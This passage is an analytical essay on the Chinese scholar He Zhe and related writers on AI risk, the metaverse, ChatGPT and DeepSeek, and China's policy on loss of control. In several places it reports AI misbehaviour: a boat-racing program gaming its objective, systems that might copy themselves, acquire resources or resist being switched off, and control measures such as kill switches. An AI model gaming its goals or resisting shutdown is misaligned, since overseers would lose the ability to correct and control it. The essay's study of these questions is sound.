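He Zhe concedes some of this with the modest phrase "first exploration", but does not answer it. Wang answers that before 2010 AI mostly followed fixed rules and could not learn, so talk of strong AI was guesswork. Deep learning gave the worry a firmer scientific basis, because machines could now find patterns for themselves, keep learning and even help to improve other machines.

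The reply is good, but some of Wang's evidence for it is poor. Wang counts the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX as a case of AI out of control. The software responsible followed fixed rules and did not learn, so the crash shows the danger of letting a bad system overrule a pilot. Wang also says that Google's AutoML could invent new AI systems entirely outside human control, but engineers set its task and the range of designs it could try. The boat-racing program is far better evidence because it pursued its objective in a way its makers did not want, which is a small version of the problem that worries Wang.

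By 2025 the subject had become respectable. The Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) reports that in July the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on how risks change in an age of superintelligence, for a forum at the next year's conference. David Daokui Li and Wu, in *A Grand Global Collaboration*, go further and want humanity to treat AI as an emerging civilisation that it has to coexist with. This attention makes it hard to dismiss He Zhe's topic of 2018 as eccentric, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real, since professors and conference organisers also follow fashions.

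The objection has also changed. *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation", 2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *二十一世紀* ("Twenty-First Century"), warns that "risk anxiety" is driving calls for early, strict and general regulation. It argues that people lump together algorithmic bias, privacy, unemployment and loss of control as if they would all happen at once, and treat all AI alike, regardless of what a given system can do or where it is used. The essay recommends matching the rules to a system's abilities, judgment and task. This is a fair criticism of any list that runs from privacy to the replacement of humans, because a translation app doesn't need the same law as a program that can spend money and run code.

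Distant risks still need some attention now. Zeng, Chen and Li's *AI会灭绝人类?* ("Will AI drive humans extinct?", 2023) includes the AI researcher Zeng Yi's views under a heading that calls near-term risks more urgent than long-term ones. Zeng nevertheless thinks developers have a duty to eliminate any risk AI poses to human survival, or at least to make it as small as they can. A government can accept both points by spending most of its effort on present harms and some of it on preparations that can't be made at short notice.

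Computer science offers a stronger argument for preparing, because it doesn't depend on forecasts. *基于可判定性理论的人工智能系统安全风险分类* (2026) sorts AI risks into three levels by what it is logically possible to know about them. At the first level, engineers can prove before use that a system is safe. At the second, they can only discover that it is unsafe, by observing a violation. If the rule is "never delete the archive", one deletion shows that the system is unsafe, but a year without any doesn't show that there will be none next year. At the third level, engineers can't even count on discovering the danger. For example, no finite record can show that a machine has permanently abandoned its original goal, since it might still return to it later.

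The classification puts today's AI below the third level but still recommends moving from proof in advance to control during operation, with limited permissions, isolation, human approval, a way to undo actions and, as a last resort, a kill switch to protect civilisation. These measures are close to what a human security system would need, and most are useful now, whatever happens with superintelligence. For example, a hospital can protect patients from an ordinary software bug by letting the software suggest a dose but not change the pump.

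## The metaverse, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and He Zhe's influence: 2022 to 2026

Up to 2020, He Zhe's writing on risk was mostly about what machines might do to people. His article *虚拟化与元宇宙：人类文明演化的奇点与治理* ("Virtualisation and the metaverse: a singularity in the evolution of human civilisation, and its governance") seems to have come out in *E-Government* in early 2022. It is about virtualisation, the movement of human activity from the physical world into digital environments. The metaverse was the most ambitious version of this at the time, a lasting virtual world in which people would work, shop, own things and meet. Facebook had renamed itself Meta a few months earlier to pursue it.

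### A singularity without superintelligence

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Writers on AI borrowed the word for the moment when machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can predict what comes next. He Zhe's title applies the term to human civilisation and connects it with virtualisation, so this singularity probably wouldn't require a superintelligent machine. It would come when so much of life had moved into digital environments that experience of the physical world was a poor guide to how people live together.

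The older work on networks suggests why that would be a turning point. A network carries messages between people who still live in physical places, where the state registers households, taxes shops and sends police. In a metaverse, the place itself is digital and a company runs it. If a designer in Chengdu sells virtual chairs to a buyer in Brazil, in a world that a Singapore company operates, three tax offices could claim the sale. If the company then deletes the chairs, it isn't obvious which court should hear the complaint, or what the buyer has lost, since the company could make a million identical ones for almost nothing.

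A government would need rules on ownership and on what the operator may delete, and a way to link a virtual character to a person it can tax or sue. These requirements are inferred from the word "governance" in the title, but they fit He Zhe's usual question about who holds which powers.

*From Virtual Reality to Metaverse* (Zeng and Bao, 2022) describes the metaverse as a convergence of technologies that already existed or were maturing, including virtual reality, blockchain, cloud computing and mobile networks. Zeng is Zeng Yi, the AI researcher who wants developers to minimise any risk to human survival. In the subtitle, he and Bao call for "co-governance" of the real and virtual worlds. If the metaverse is a combination of known technologies, regulators already have some control over most of its parts, and the word "singularity" looks too strong.

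The word also fits gradual change poorly. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day and spends six of them online has moved 37.5% of waking life into digital environments, and nothing special happens when that share reaches 50%. Li Youmei points out that several kinds of society exist in China at once, which makes a single turning point even harder to find, because a village and a software park would reach it decades apart.

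Mei Peng, Ding Yi and Wang Qi (2024), He Zhe's colleagues at the Central Party School, take a more practical view of the metaverse. In *元宇宙在数字政务领域的应用探索* ("Exploring applications of the metaverse in digital government"), they look for ways to use it in public administration. They think digital government has reached bottlenecks that more data or better technology alone cannot clear, and they hope a "government metaverse" will open a new route. They treat the metaverse as a place where government offices can operate, whereas He Zhe's title presents it as a change in civilisation that governments have to catch up with.

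By 2024, most of the public excitement had moved from the metaverse to chatbots. He Zhe's broader term has lasted better than "metaverse" because it also applies to chatbots. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening has moved part of their social life into a digital environment without using a headset.

### ChatGPT and the fear of foreign models

He Zhe's next subject was the chatbot. *ChatGPT等新一代人工智能技术的社会影响及其治理* ("The social impact of ChatGPT and other new-generation AI technologies, and its governance") dates from 2023. It seems to be a collective feature, like the later one on DeepSeek, so not every prediction or proposal in it should be credited to He Zhe.

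The title nearly repeats that of the 2020 article but replaces "risks" with "impact", which leaves room for benefits. ChatGPT made the older concerns much less speculative. Competition with AI for work was still a forecast for most office staff in 2020, but three years later a program could draft a clerk's notices.

General-purpose systems are also hard to regulate by use. Zhang Min and Li Qian had proposed classifying uses as free, restricted or prohibited. One chatbot can polish a speech, give medical advice and help write a scam, so the same product falls into all three classes. A law could still punish the scam, but a regulator could not settle much by approving or banning the chatbot.

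Chinese scholars also worried in 2023 that the best models were American, a concern more about who controlled the technology than about the technology itself. The legal scholar Liu Yanhong warned that a foreign system handling large amounts of Chinese data could spread hostile ideology and violate the country's digital sovereignty.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, moved quickly, publishing draft rules in April 2023. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect that August. The measures hold providers responsible for the content their services produce and require a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion. They don't cover models that a company develops but never offers to the public. This exemption is reasonable if the harm comes from what a chatbot tells people. But the measures do much less about loss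 of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system, because that could begin inside a laboratory before the public has heard of the model.

### Intelligence from a socket

According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), the release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 put Chinese models at the global frontier and seems to have surprised China's own leaders. They responded with new confidence, inviting AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, encouraging local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, and promising to create and improve AI laws.

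He Zhe shows much of the same confidence when commenting on DeepSeek. He Zhe expects people to get general AI much as they now get electricity, from a grid that reaches everywhere, and calls this efficient and almost inevitable. Companies would compete to supply it, but their standards for access would gradually converge, first among companies and eventually at the national level, creating a countrywide computing infrastructure.

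The comparison with electricity works well for competition. A family can replace its kettle without rewiring the kitchen because every kettle fits the socket. With a common standard for access, a hospital could switch model suppliers without rebuilding its software, and suppliers would have to keep their prices down. But electricity is the same whether it comes from a dam or a coal plant, while two models may read the same X-ray differently. The hospital could connect a new model in an afternoon, but it would then need months to find out whether the model was safe for its patients.

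He Zhe departs from the grid comparison on access. A grid supplies anything with the right plug, but the third recommendation in the comments, where the robot dog and the talking tree appear, is to legislate on where general AI may be used and who or what may connect to it. To enforce this, the supplier would have to know what kind of device is connecting, which a power company generally doesn't. Common standards could help by making every device identify itself, but somebody would then hold a register of every connected object in the country, including those in people's bedrooms.

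Such a rule would be hard to apply to DeepSeek's models because the company publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can download a model and run it privately. A rule enforced on suppliers would cover the tree in a city park that gets its intelligence from one, but not the robot dog whose owner runs a model in the garage.

He Zhe ends his comments optimistically, saying that China's many new models have laid a solid technical foundation for a "general AI society" in China and elsewhere, and given everyone cheaper and more efficient products to choose from. In the same feature, Qiu Lin is even more excited, comparing DeepSeek to the hammer thrown through the screen in Apple's "1984" advertisement. He Zhe's image of a grid is calmer and probably better for officials, because they have to run the technology afterwards.

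### Planning for an AI Chernobyl

That same year Weng, the doctoral student at the School who wants designers to plan for an AI Chernobyl, took up the older fear of disaster. Weng studies national security policy and law on a grant from the same state fund as He Zhe's, but under a major project on national security law.

Weng gives two reasons why AI accidents differ from ordinary ones. People and AI systems reach conclusions in such different ways that neither can fully follow the other, and automated decisions can be irreversible. A self-driving car can spot a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second. At 60 kilometres an hour, it travels about 1.7 metres in that time. A passenger who needs a full second to react travels nearly 17 metres first, and so would learn of a sensor error only after the car had acted on it.

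Weng complains that risk research neglects the future, and therefore demands that regulators track an accident's effects on later generations, such as the energy AI has used up or the skills people have lost.

Some of the resulting proposals are sensible engineering. A city that runs its services with the latest algorithm should keep a basic offline version, so that it can still supply water and power if the algorithm becomes dangerous. Critical systems should have a physical cut-off that works like a circuit breaker and doesn't depend on their software. This fits rather well with He Zhe's grid, which would supply households with intelligence the way they now get electricity. It also has the same gap as the grid, because a breaker at the supplier can't stop a copy running in a garage.

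Other proposals are much harder to imagine in practice. Weng would class any model that can write code by itself as high-risk and audit its reasoning every month. Leading models now routinely write code, so this class would include nearly all of them, though it may have sounded selective in early 2025. Robot owners would pay a deposit proportional to the most damage their robot could do. Developers would be responsible for life for extreme failures, so the developer of an open model could be held responsible decades later for a version that a stranger had altered.

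The boldest idea is a worldwide freeze. If any region detected an extreme danger in one AI system, it could force every similar system in the world to disable the relevant functions until a global safety assessment was complete. This would stop a fault from spreading while officials debated what to do. It would also let one government shut down a rival's hospitals or factories by raising a false alarm, deliberately or by mistake. States are unlikely to give each other that power when they can't agree on rules for autonomous weapons.

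Weng also wants designers to treat the worst cases as certain to happen. This assumption is useful for getting engineers to build the cut-off, but it is a poor basis for dividing a budget because it gives the state no reason to prepare for a one-in-a-hundred disaster before a one-in-a-million one. Weng's last suggestion, borrowed from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, is that some people in critical fields might live entirely apart from AI so that no AI could learn how they think. Weng admits that this sounds like science fiction.

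### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Official policy has moved toward this subject more cautiously. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which includes the danger that a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. A second version a year later added preventing loss of control to its principles. The framework is guidance, so companies don't break the law by ignoring it.

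This caution is in some tension with the push to adopt AI after DeepSeek. If a water company connects a model to its pumps this year, the model will be running before legislators agree on the rules, and the company will then have a reason to resist any rule that requires removing it.

Xi Jinping gave the principle top-level backing in a July 2026 speech that called for AI always to be kept under human control. Two months earlier, the Chinese and American leaders had agreed at a meeting in Beijing to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

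By late 2026 China had a clear principle, some technical guidance and an agreement to talk with Washington. None of this specifies when an engineer should stop a training run, which is roughly what Weng's safety thresholds would have to do.

### Being read and being followed

He Zhe wrote about human security six years before the framework mentioned loss of control, but its drafters could have taken the idea from other writers or from a film. Zhao Tingyang, Wang Yanyu and many foreign researchers had expressed similar fears by 2020.

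There is better evidence that other scholars read He Zhe. At least one later Chinese article on the risks of AI cites the 2016 piece on how government should adapt. The editors of *E-Government* also included He Zhe in their feature on DeepSeek, which suggests some standing among people who study digital government. The evidence is weaker in AI safety research. Wang's 2020 survey leaves He Zhe out. Weng, who works at the same institution on a closely related subject, cites Zhao among 32 references but not He Zhe. The Fudan report on superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues names 12 writers and 11 advisers, but not He Zhe. Three omissions don't show that the field ignores He Zhe, since scholars often overlook each other, but they make it hard to describe the 2018 article as the field's foundation.

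He Zhe's post at the Party School could give him influence that citation counts don't measure. An official who hears a lecture there may later ask who is responsible for their city's new software, without ever citing the lecturer. Chinese scholars also write internal reports for leaders, which outsiders seldom see, and a leader's handwritten comment on one can matter far more than a hundred citations. His post makes both routes possible, but showing that he had influence through either would require evidence such as an official's recollection or a drafting record.

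The connection to policy is easier to see for the scholars and scientists around the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association, which appeared in early 2025, links existing institutions and serves as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, is among the prominent scientists behind it. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, chaired the national expert committee that issued China's AI governance principles in 2019. Zeng Yi, who leads a Beijing safety institute in the network, served on the United Nations advisory body on AI. Their committee seats show that somebody in power asked for their advice, but not that the government followed it.

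Some of these people have also been talking to Americans for years. CISS, founded by the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The two governments therefore had people to call on when they agreed to start their own dialogue.

The work has also become more collective. He Zhe's earlier article on human security was one professor's outline of a system for all of humanity. *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"; Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the period since China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, was written by a team of 13. A large team can follow many countries' rules, and a laboratory can test whether a model resists being switched off. He Zhe's advantage is a knowledge of how Chinese offices divide their powers, which somebody will need when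 one of those tests goes badly and ministries disagree about which of them is responsible.
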